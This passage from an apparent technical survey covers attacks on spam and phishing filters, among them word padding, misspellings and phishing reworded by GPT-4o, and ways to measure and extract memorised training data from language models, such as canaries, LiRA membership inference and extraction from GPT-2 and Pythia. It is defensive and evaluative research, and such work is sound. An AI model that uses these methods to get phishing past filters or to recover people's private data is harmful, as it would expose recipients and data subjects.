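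Retraining also makes innocent words lower the scores of legitimate messages by less. If each of the eight words in the example rises from −0.4 to −0.1, the disguised advertisement scores 3.2 and the filter blocks it. But a customer's letter containing the same eight words rises from 0.0 to 2.4, so the filter blocks it too. Lowd and Meek reported how much spam the retrained filters caught, but not how much legitimate mail they wrongly blocked.

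The benefit can also wear off. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated their game for many rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers dropped the words that had become suspicious, the filter stopped treating those words as suspicious after its next training run, and spammers started using them again. A provider that trains only on the latest week's mail could fall into this cycle, so it should keep older disguised spam in the training set.

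**Spreading weight over many words.** Lowd and Meek trained a second maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words, though it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expect an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. Suppose the provider halves the innocent weights in the example to −0.2, so the spammer needs 15 words. An invoice with ten innocent words and advertising language worth 4.0 points would then score 2.0 instead of 0.0, and the filter would block it.

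The filter should also score as many of a message's words as possible. Ke and colleagues found that messages were harder to disguise when the filter scored a larger share of their words, so the common practice of discarding less informative words can help spammers. But a filter that scores more words may also learn accidental patterns from rare ones.

A filter can also judge the parts of a message separately, so that innocent words in one part don't cancel out an advertisement in another. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes work by Jorgensen and others, who report that this approach, called multiple instance learning, is more robust to added words. Its false positives are likely to be messages that forward or quote spam in order to discuss it, since one bad part can get the whole message classified as spam.

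**Limiting feedback to senders.** Customers have to know which folder their mail is in, so the provider can't hide the filter's verdict from a spammer who has an account. It can look for and restrict accounts that receive thousands of messages differing by a single word. Automated alerts and receipts also differ by only a few words, so this would affect some legitimate mail.

Random noise in the verdicts made the task harder for people with 20 attempts, but Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can send each test message several times and take the majority verdict. With 10% of verdicts reversed, sending three copies reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If the provider applied the same noise to all mail, about a tenth of legitimate messages would go to the spam folder, which customers would not accept.

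Even a complete block on feedback has limited value. Without feedback, a spammer who guessed well would have needed 112 words instead of 29 to get past the naive Bayes filter. He can also train his own filter and use it to find good words. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that words found this way got spam past traditional filters even when the attacker knew nothing about the target.

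## Testing neural spam filters against reworded and machine-written messages

A word-scoring filter gives each word the same weight in every message. A neural filter turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embeddings in ways learned from training mail, so a word's effect depends on the words around it. "Free" may raise the spam score a lot in "claim your free watch" and hardly at all in "feel free to call". Innocent words that get one spam message past the filter may therefore do little to help another.

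Small edits can still move the score. Let F be the filter's spam score and eᵢ the embedding of word i. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is e′ changes the score by roughly

ΔF ≈ gᵢ · (e′ − eᵢ)

where gᵢ, the gradient, shows how the score responds to small changes in eᵢ. The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger, and the edits interact. But if twelve substitutions each took 0.05 off the score, a message would drop from 0.95 to 0.35. An attacker with white-box access can calculate gᵢ. Anyone else has to estimate a word's influence by changing it and watching the score.

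### Ranking the words

Most attacks on neural text filters rank the words of a message by influence, edit the most influential ones first and stop when the verdict changes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, by Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, compares the replace-one score, an existing ranking method, with spam weights and attention weights, which the paper introduced to spam filtering.

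Replace-one score: R(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, u, …, xₙ)

Spam weight: W(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ)

Here u is a placeholder for a word the filter doesn't know. The replace-one score measures how much a word matters in its own message, but it requires a query for every word of every message, which took hours. To get the spam weight, the attacker submits each word alone, once, and reuses the result. This took less than a minute, but the spam weight ignores context, so "free" would get the same score in both phrases above.

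A filter with an attention layer gives each word an attention weight, which is its share of the model's attention. A spammer cannot see these weights in the provider's filter and would have to take them from a model of his own, although the paper treats all three methods as black-box.

### Six neural filters under attack

The researchers built six filters. The LSTM processes the words in order and keeps a running memory, and the attention filter adds an attention layer to the LSTM. The convolutional network (CNN) detects short sequences of words. The dense network connects every position in the message to every unit of the next layer. The transformer compares each word with all the others. DistilBERT is a small transformer that other researchers had pretrained on general text.

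They used three public collections, SpamAssassin (9,354 messages), Enron (33,716) and TREC 2007 (75,419), with 80% of each for training and 20% for testing. The character attacks swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced 30% of the letters in chosen words. The word attacks deleted words or replaced them with synonyms, antonyms or the unknown-word placeholder. On the Enron mail, with 3% of the corpus chosen by spam weights, accuracy changed as follows:

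| Filter | No attack | Unknown-word placeholder | Letters inserted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 64.4% | 96.3% |
| Dense | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.4% | 96.8% |
| CNN | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.1% | 97.1% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 97.4% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 96.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 63.7% | 93.8% |

These errors were mostly legitimate messages flagged as spam, although the paper's text explains them as failures to catch spam. In the worst case, the LSTM flagged 3,006 of 3,247 legitimate messages and missed only 3 of 3,497 spam messages. Under every word and character attack chosen by spam weights, each filter still caught about 96% of spam or more. Accuracy fell because the researchers also edited the legitimate mail, removing the words that made it look innocent. Spammers can't edit other people's mail, so this part of the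 study provides little evidence about evasion.

The replace-one score did get some spam through. Hotoğlu (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters*, the master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the counts for the other two collections. The share of spam missed was:

| Filter | Enron, no attack | Enron, placeholder | Enron, letters inserted | SpamAssassin, no attack | SpamAssassin, letters inserted |
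|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 32.5% |
| Dense | 2.0% | 48.1% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| CNN | 1.0% | 36.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 19.9% |
| Attention | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 17.8% |
| Transformer | 3.1% | 6.9% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.5% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 11.5% |

The same misspelling attack got 2.7% of spam past a filter in one collection and 32.5% past the same kind of filter in another. A provider therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on a public collection applies to its own mail.

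The results of the sentence attacks are hard to interpret. According to the paper, the researchers added legitimate sentences to spam and spam sentences to legitimate mail. The CNN missed 78% of spam that contained legitimate sentences, which makes sense. But four other filters missed much more spam only when the researchers added spam sentences, and adding those to legitimate mail should not affect how much spam a filter misses. Two rows for different filters are also identical, so the table probably contains errors.

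### Which altered messages would still work

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can did not have people read the altered messages, and they acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether the messages are still spam. The placeholder is the least realistic edit because it is a symbol used inside the filter, which a recipient would never see as a normal word. Deleting the most influential words may remove the offer itself, and replacing words with antonyms can reverse its meaning.

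Misspellings lie somewhere in between. Adding 10% more letters turns "localhost" into "locialhost", but the 30% used in the tests turns it into "loscahblhost". A whole message like that would put off many readers. Synonyms usually preserve the meaning, but they were among the weakest attacks. Adding a sentence leaves the original offer intact.

Other character attacks leave the message easier to read. Boucher and others, whose work the 2025 paper reviews, used invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look like ordinary ones. The displayed message hardly changes, but the filter receives different text.

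### Spam written by a language model

For the paragraph attack, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can used GPT-3.5 to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, then tested the six filters trained on Enron mail on them. Five of the filters missed between 92% and 94% of the spam, and their overall accuracy was between 32% and 46%, worse than chance. DistilBERT missed only 2% of the spam but also flagged 56% of the legitimate messages, so it classified most of the machine-written mail as spam.

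The spam was obvious, with one sample offering half-price shopping with a free phone and another a free holiday in the Maldives. The filters were trained on mail written about two decades earlier, and the paper names the age of the collections as a likely weakness. The test had no comparison group of recent spam written by people, so it can't separate the effect of machine writing from that of old training data.

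### Rephrased phishing in Gmail and other filters

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) also tested commercial filters in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing messages from the Nazario collection and 400 from collections of "Nigerian" advance-fee fraud. They told the model to keep the sender and the request, remove deadlines, threats and sums of money, and greet the recipient by name. In one version they gave it only instructions, and in the other they added three worked examples.

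The researchers sent the messages to Gmail accounts and recorded which folder they landed in. They also ran them through Proofpoint, a commercial mail-security product, SpamAssassin and three simple classifiers trained on other parts of the same collections. The share of phishing missed was:

| Filter | Nazario: original | Instructions | Examples | Fraud: original | Instructions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
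| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 5.5% | 13.7% | 30.3% | 3.0% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Support vector machine | 7.5% | 11.2% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 20.5% |
| Logistic regression | 5.2% | 14.2% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 16.3% | 18.3% |

These percentages are based on the paper's counts of missed phishing messages. They differ slightly from the detection rates the paper reports, which combine phishing and legitimate mail.

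Rewording clearly helped the attacker, although Gmail still caught four out of five messages in its worst result. It is less certain why rewording helped. Both collections are public, so a commercial filter may catch the originals because they closely resemble known phishing messages, and any thorough rewording would remove the resemblance. Testing the filters on messages reworded by people would show how much the language model's style adds to the effect.

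Afane and colleagues also used five language models as filters, asking each for a verdict three times and taking the majority. On the fraud messages rewritten with examples, Llama 3 missed 8.3%, GPT-4o 8.8%, Claude 3 Sonnet 9.3%, GPT-3.5 15.8% and Gemini 1.5 22.3%. All five missed more than Proofpoint, which missed 6.0%. Llama 3 passed one reworded storage notice because the message created no sense of urgency, even though the model's explanation included the sender's unofficial-looking address. Newer models have since replaced all five, and commercial filters change constantly, so these figures describe the models and filters of 2024.

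A delivered message also has to persuade someone. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), researchers sent phishing mail to 112 people. Between 30% and 44% clicked a link in messages written by GPT-4, compared with 19–28% for ordinary phishing from online databases and 69–79% for messages that people wrote using a set of rules called the V-Triad. This experiment measured only persuasion, and Afane and colleagues measured only filtering, so neither study gives the share of messages that would both arrive and get a click.

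### Spam inside a picture

Spammers also put their text in images, where a text filter can't read it. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers*, Phung and Stamp (2021) attacked neural networks that detect such images. Of the existing methods they tested, universal perturbation worked best. It finds one pattern of small pixel changes that causes errors on many different images, so a spammer can calculate it once and reuse it for a whole campaign. They then combined the pattern with natural image features, which lowered accuracy further and took less computing time per image. Unlike nearly all changes to words, pixel changes can be too faint to notice.

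### Defences for the text

**Training on altered examples.** Lowd and Meek restored their word-scoring filters by retraining them on disguised spam, and Afane and colleagues tried the same with phishing that GPT-4 and Llama 3 had rephrased. On reworded phishing, the three simple classifiers improved by 10% to 13%, and the support vector machine reached 94.4% accuracy. But this test set contained only phishing, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The gain means little until someone measures the false positive rate on legitimate mail. The rewritten training and test messages also came from similar prompts, so the gain might be smaller on messages rewritten by a different model or in a different style.

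A filter with a fixed vocabulary may discard a misspelling such as "locialhost" as unknown. This is probably why inserting letters into words in the Enron mail had nearly the same effect on the LSTM and the CNN as deleting the words. Google's *RETVec* (2023) tolerates misspellings because it builds a word's embedding from its characters and is trained to place misspelled versions close to the original.

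Published results for RETVec are mixed. On a collection of news articles, an attack called TextBugger cut accuracy from 90.6% to 9.9% for a classifier that split text at spaces, and from between 91.4% and 93.7% to between 23.7% and 34.3% for three classifiers using RETVec. RETVec clearly helped, but the attack still succeeded on most articles. Under a milder attack by Pruthi and others, RETVec gave no clear advantage: its classifiers kept 77.4% to 84.6% accuracy, and the simpler one kept 84.2%. These tests also used news articles rather than spam, and a misspelling-tolerant encoding does nothing against a fluent rewrite with no misspellings.

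### Signals outside the text

A mail service also judges where a message came from and what it links to. Sender authentication checks whether the sending server may use the domain in the address and whether the message carries that domain's valid signature. This stops a phisher from convincingly forging a bank's exact address, but he can still register a similar domain and authenticate mail from it. Reputation checks help because a newly registered domain has no history of wanted mail. The service can also check links against lists of known phishing sites and detect when thousands of accounts receive related messages within minutes. Rewording every copy makes the messages harder to match by text, but they may still share a link or a server.

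Suppose rewording makes the provider's text classifier miss 20% of phishing messages, and the other signals catch 90% of those. Then only 2% reach the inbox. If the attacker sends from a trusted supplier's stolen account and asks for a reply instead of including a link, the other signals might catch only 10% of the missed messages, so 18% would reach the inbox. A weak text classifier therefore matters most for attacks that the other signals are least likely to catch.

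The Hotoğlu experiments tested filters only on text with links, numbers and punctuation removed, so the results apply to at most one component of a mail service. The Gmail test is closer to real use because it tested the whole service. But the paper doesn't report how the sending domains were authenticated or what reputation they had, and a test on this scale is very different from a campaign of millions of messages. Google's claim that Gmail blocks 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware is also hard to compare with these results, since much of that mail may come in bulk from senders that already have a poor reputation.

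### What would count as evasion in practice

The mail provider can run a better experiment on accounts it owns. It would send each phishing message in three versions: the original, one reworded by a person and one reworded by a current language model. All would come from matched domains with the same age, authentication, links and sending rate. Using recent phishing that isn't in any public collection would prevent the filter from recognising old examples. To tell a miss rate of 2% from one of 5%, the provider would need roughly 600 messages of each kind. It should also send ordinary business mail through the same filter to check that a low miss rate doesn't come from blocking legitimate messages such as invoices.

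For every message, the provider should log the text classifier's score, the other signals and the final folder. If the text score falls after rewording but the message still goes to spam, the attack has beaten the classifier but not the service as a whole. Evidence that real attackers succeed by rewording would have to come from delivered mail, for example a campaign that customers report more often after its wording changes while its domains, links and volume stay the same.

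## Measuring what a model remembers about its training data

Before releasing its writing assistant, the mail provider can plant made-up secrets in the training mail and see how well the model learned them. It can also test whether an outsider could tell which messages were in the training mail, and whether the assistant completes a real message from its opening words.

### Planted secrets

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) measures memorisation with canaries, random sequences that a tester adds to the training data. A canary has a fixed format, such as a short sentence ending in nine digits, with blanks that the tester fills at random. Learning random digits can't help a model predict any other text, so if the model assigns them a higher probability than other random digits, it must have memorised the canary.

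After training, the tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the canary and to every other number that could have filled the blanks. The canary's rank is its place in this list, with the most probable number first. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where |R| is the number of candidates. Nine digits give a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20. At rank 500 million it is 1, which is roughly what to expect from a model that has memorised nothing, as Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains. The maximum depends on the format. For a four-digit code it is only 13.3, so exposures from different formats are not directly comparable.

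If the model never learned the canary, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of E or more is 2 to the power −E. A tester who plants 1,000 different canaries should therefore expect about one to reach an exposure of 10 or more by chance, even if the model learned none of them.

In one experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, the canary ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, and the canary's was 2, so someone who typed only the fixed words would probably not have seen the canary in the output. Ranking can reveal memorisation that the model's ordinary output does not. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses ranking on fine-tuned models for this reason, and compares them with a model fine-tuned without canaries to check that the canaries have not harmed performance.

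Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so the tester can score a random sample instead. If 10 of 10,000 sampled numbers are at least as probable as the canary, the exposure is about 10. If none are, the tester can fit a smooth curve to the sample's scores and use it to estimate how far beyond them the canary lies.

Google used this test on Smart Compose, which completes sentences in Gmail and learned from the mail of millions of users. The testers added canaries of five or seven random words to a billion training sequences, inserting each one between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, far too low to extract the canary. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised a canary after four insertions. The mail provider's fine-tuning set may be closer in size to the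 translation model's. The provider should therefore run its own test with the real model's training settings, planting some canaries once and others ten or a hundred times.

### Was this message in the training mail?

The simplest membership inference attack flags a message as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This can wrongly flag messages that are easy to predict, such as a standard holiday notice, which has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

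In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models to help determine whether an example was in a model's training set. The attacker trains several shadow models, of the same general type as the target, on his own data, so he knows which examples each one trained on. He then trains a classifier to tell from a shadow model's outputs whether it trained on a given example, and applies the classifier to the target.

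Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use shadow models to work out what score to expect for each individual example. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) has four steps:

1. Train many shadow models, half with the message in their training data and half without it.
2. Record every shadow model's score for the message. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the rest.
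3. Get the target model's score for the message and calculate Λ = p(score | in training data) / p(score | not in training data).
4. Call the message a member of the training set if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

For a language model, the score can be the average loss per token. Suppose the loss on a customer's letter averages 2.6 in shadow models that trained on it and 3.0 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The assistant's loss is 2.5, half a standard deviation below the first average and two and a half below the second. Then

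Λ = exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20

A loss of 2.5 is 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training mail as if it wasn't. The probability that it was also depends on what share of the suspected letters were in the training mail. If that share is one in 100, a loss of 2.5 raises the probability for this letter from 1% to about 17%.

The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every message if each model trains on a random half of the data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues mostly used 256 of them. A provider without enough compute for this could start with the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data as a warning sign. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows this ratio, which can be calculated without shadow models.

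### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge membership-inference attacks by their accuracy on a test set in which half the examples came from the model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue that this measure hides the most serious leaks. In their example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same accuracy as an attack that is right 50.05% of the time for any user, even though the second attack exposes no one.

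They recommend reporting the true positive rate, the share of members that the attack finds, at a very low false positive rate. These are some of their results for a classifier of small photographs:

| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Shadow models, guessing only on unusual examples | 53.5% | 2.2% |
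| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The third attack has the lowest accuracy but finds far more members than the first two. The loss threshold gets its accuracy mainly from recognising non-members. Of the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, which should be the most likely to be members, only 48% were in the training data.

Suppose an outsider has 10,000 messages, 100 of which were in the training mail. An attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% has an average accuracy of 60%. It flags 60 members and 3,960 other messages, so fewer than 2% of the messages it flags are members. An attack with LiRA's rates in the table flags about 8 members and 10 others, so nearly half are members. If the training mail came from a clinic, this second attack would seriously breach the privacy of about eight patients.

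As with the spam filter's golden dataset, measuring such a low rate takes a large sample, here at least 10,000 non-members.

### Completing a training text

DFRLab's test with the RT article was a form of discoverable extraction. In the usual version, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether the model reproduces the next 50 exactly. Most published tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the output is the same every time.

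*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how a test that uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can miss a memorised text. In one example, the model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens but ranked the 37th second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, as many chatbots do, had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage in one attempt.

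Their version of the test uses this probability, written p_z. The tester doesn't need to generate thousands of answers to find it. It is enough to feed the model the true text once and multiply together the probabilities it gives to each correct token. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success reaches p when

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which means n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

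If the assistant produces a passage once in 1,000 samples on average, an attacker needs at least log(0.5)/log(0.999) = 692.8, or 693, attempts for an even chance of seeing it. A 90% chance takes 2,302 attempts. With a limit of 100 requests a day, an attacker would need about a week to reach an even chance with one account, or a day with seven. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that do not write strictly from left to right.

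Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10,000 messages from the Enron archive on models from the Pythia family, whose training data included that archive. The model with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3% of the messages with greedy decoding and 9.04% with random sampling and unlimited attempts. The second figure was limited by the sampling method, which considered only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and so could never produce a passage that needed any other token.

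The greedy result can also exaggerate the risk from an ordinary user. If a message counts as extracted only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, it takes more than 17 attempts per message to match the greedy rate on the same model. Greedy decoding can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia with 1 billion parameters leaked more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under random sampling, whatever the number of attempts.

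With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. The researchers checked this with 10,000 messages from another mail collection that the model had not trained on. Within 500,000 attempts, and with at least a 90% chance of success, the model could produce 0.3% of these messages, compared with 4.4% of the Enron messages. The two collections contain different kinds of mail, which may explain part of the gap, but most of the Enron matches must come from memorisation.

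### What makes a model remember more

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports earlier findings that language models memorise more as they get larger, as a text is repeated more often in training, and as the tester supplies more of the text. In the Enron results, larger models also reproduced more. With greedy decoding, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 12 billion parameters reproduced 0.76%, 1.3% and 3.07% of the messages, respectively. The largest could reproduce 16.07% with unlimited random sampling.

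Repetition is a particular problem in mail because a customer's signature, with a name and telephone number, may appear in every message they send. Removing duplicate messages leaves these signatures in place. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested telephone numbers that occurred repeatedly in Pythia's training data and found that the extraction rate rose with the number of copies. Training for several passes over the same mail also repeats its contents.

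A longer opening makes memorized text easier to extract because it leaves fewer plausible continuations. *The Secret Sharer* added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the combined text. Given the sentence's opening words and the first two to four digits of the number, the model supplied the remaining digits.

That model had only about 600,000 parameters, far too few to store all the news text, and the researchers stopped training before its performance on unseen text began to decline. A small model and early stopping are therefore not enough to prevent memorisation. Training settings also affect how much a model memorises. *The Secret Sharer* reports large differences in exposure between models that predicted ordinary text about equally well, so a provider who measures both exposure and prediction quality can sometimes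 find settings that reduce memorisation without losing quality.

### The dispute over language models

Membership inference has worked fairly well against classifiers and fine-tuned models, but much less well on pretraining data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the training part of the Pile, a large public text collection, and non-members from its test part. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the whole collection, the five attacks on the largest model had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. None exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

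The paper gives two main explanations. Developers usually train on a huge corpus for about one pass, so each text has little influence on the model. Members and non-members are also hard to separate because their text overlaps. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the "unseen" Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data.

Other papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. Many of those tests used texts written before the model's training cut-off as members and newer texts as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising a text's date. Al Sahili and colleagues describe work by Meeus and others in which a classifier that only counted words, without querying the model, was almost perfectly accurate on such tests. A high score on a test like this is therefore no evidence that the model leaks anything. To measure what the model itself reveals, a tester needs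 members and non-members that differ as little as possible, although critics have faulted Duan and colleagues for deliberately minimising those differences.

The five attacks may simply have been too weak, since none of them used LiRA's many shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, settled part of this question by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models against each target. After one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, they got these results:

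| Parameters of the target (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack, but they did leak more when the researchers kept the training set the same size for all models. More passes over the data also helped the attacker. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes over half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A provider that fine-tunes for several passes should therefore not be reassured by the weak results on pretraining.

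*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) describes CAMIA, an attack that needs no shadow models. CAMIA tracks the loss from token to token, because a model tends to become certain faster on text from its training data. It also adjusts for repetitive text, which is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. In a test with scientific papers on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, CAMIA found 32.00% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.11% for an earlier attack, according to *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, a post by Brave, where several of CAMIA's developers work.

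These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-chance results. Random guessing would find about 1% of members at that false positive rate, and the best AUC that Duan and colleagues report for a Pythia model of this size on scientific papers is 0.53. The CAMIA test was probably easier, perhaps because its non-members shared less text with the training data. CAMIA beat other attacks on the same test, which is good evidence that it is better than they are, but the 32% is not a general detection rate. Nobody has published a LiRA test of this kind on a model the size of a leading commercial one.

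### What a membership score proves about one document

Even a strong attack's most confident guesses are often wrong. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues scored about 14 million texts, half of which were in the training set. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were not in the training set. Retraining the model on the same texts in a different order also changed the attack's guesses about many of them.

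A score can raise or lower the odds that a single document was in the training data, but it rarely proves it either way. To state a false positive rate, the tester needs similar documents that were certainly not in the training data, and a fair set may be impossible to find for a newspaper article published years before training. A high score may also come from quotations or copies elsewhere on the web. Conversely, Duan and colleagues found that changing a few words in a training text made the attacks classify it as a non-member.

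An author can get much better evidence by putting a random number in the document before publishing it. The other numbers the author might have drawn then serve as a fair comparison. An exposure of 20 would occur by luck only about once in a million, so it would be strong evidence that the model had trained on some copy of the document. The test requires the model's token probabilities, which a chatbot may not provide, and it would not show where the developer got the copy.

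Showing that a text was in the training data does not mean that anyone can recover it from the model. Of the 713 correctly identified members, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership scores also do little to help an attacker choose among possible completions. Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 candidates for each of 1,000 openings and ranked them with several membership tests. Most tests did no better than picking the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability, and the best were only slightly better.

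### How a test can understate the risk

An exact-match test counts a completion as a failure if one comma is wrong, even when the customer's address is correct. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues also define a looser test that accepts any completion within a chosen distance of the original. This test takes more computation because many completions can qualify. The provider could instead search the assistant's answers for the sensitive part alone, such as the address or account number.

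Testers also have to guess what an attacker will type. A customer's former colleague may have several pages of old correspondence, and using them as a prompt could extract far more than a 50-token opening would. Some attackers have recovered training text from commercial models with prompts that did not resemble it.

Canaries can understate what a model has memorized if they appear less often in the training data than the secrets they stand for. If a customer's signature appears 2,000 times in the training mail, a canary planted ten times is a poor guide to whether the model has memorized the telephone number in that signature. The canary's position in the training data also affects the result. In *The Secret Sharer*, exposure jumped just after the model trained on a canary and then tended to fall until the canary appeared again. A tester who plants every canary near the beginning will underestimate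 how well the model remembers the last mail it trained on.

A failed membership attack is weak evidence of safety because a better attack may succeed. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet. An average extraction rate of 1% across all messages could include a rate of 20% for messages that contain account numbers, so the provider should measure the rate for each kind of sensitive information separately and report the opening length, sampling method and number of attempts with every result.

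## What extraction attacks have recovered from trained models

To extract a model's training data, an outsider must make the model produce memorised material and then recognise it among the model's other output. Researchers have recovered faces, contact details, photographs and nearly complete novels this way. Proving that the output came from the training data has often been harder than obtaining it.

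### A face from a name

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. The model took a photograph and gave a confidence score for each person it had been trained to recognise. Their attack, a form of model inversion, repeatedly adjusted the pixels of an image x to raise the score for a chosen name:

minimise 1 − f_name(x)

The attack produced a blurred likeness, not a copy of any training photograph. The likeness identified a person because every training photograph under that name showed the same face. The label "spam" covers messages from thousands of senders, so the same attack on the mail provider's spam filter would produce only a mixture of typical spam words, which wouldn't identify anyone.

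### Generate, rank and check

Extraction attacks try to recover exact text from a model's training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenAI's GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. The pages were public, which limited the harm, but OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers couldn't design the attack around it.

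The researchers first generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They gave the model no prompt for two-thirds of the samples, and for half of those they made the first 20 tokens more random. For the remaining third, they prompted it with five to ten tokens from other web pages.

Next, they ranked the samples. Memorised text has a low perplexity, but so does "I love you" repeated fifty times. They therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with another measure of how predictable the text was, such as its size after ordinary file compression:

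score = ln(perplexity) / compressed size in bits

The score divides how hard a text is for GPT-2 to predict by the text's compressed size, and a low score suggests memorisation. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, but they compress to almost nothing, so their score stays high. A random serial number hardly compresses at all, so if GPT-2 predicts it easily, it was probably in the training data.

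Finally, the researchers picked 1,800 high-ranking samples, searched the web for each one and asked OpenAI to look for them in the training data. They confirmed that 604 (33.5%) were memorised. The best combination of generation and ranking methods had a success rate of 67%, compared with 9% for ranking unprompted samples by perplexity alone.

Most of the 604 texts were fairly harmless, including 109 news items, 79 log files or error reports and 54 licences or legal notices. But 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One sample gave a person's name, address, email address, telephone number and fax number.

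Some of these texts appeared in only one training document, though often many times within it. One random string of 87 characters occurred ten times on a single page. Another page listed certain Reddit links repeatedly. GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Removing duplicate pages would not have removed these repeats.

A leak can also be hard to reproduce. The researchers found 273 memorised texts by prompting GPT-2 with short openings from the web. None reliably reappeared when they reused the same opening, but nearly all did when they supplied all the text that had come before the memorised part.

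### Millions of strings, and ten thousand from ChatGPT

The texts confirmed as extracted from GPT-2 made up about 0.00001% of its training data. But when testers prompted other models with real training text, the models could complete roughly 1% of it. Either attackers without the training data were far less successful, or researchers failed to recognise most of what they had extracted.

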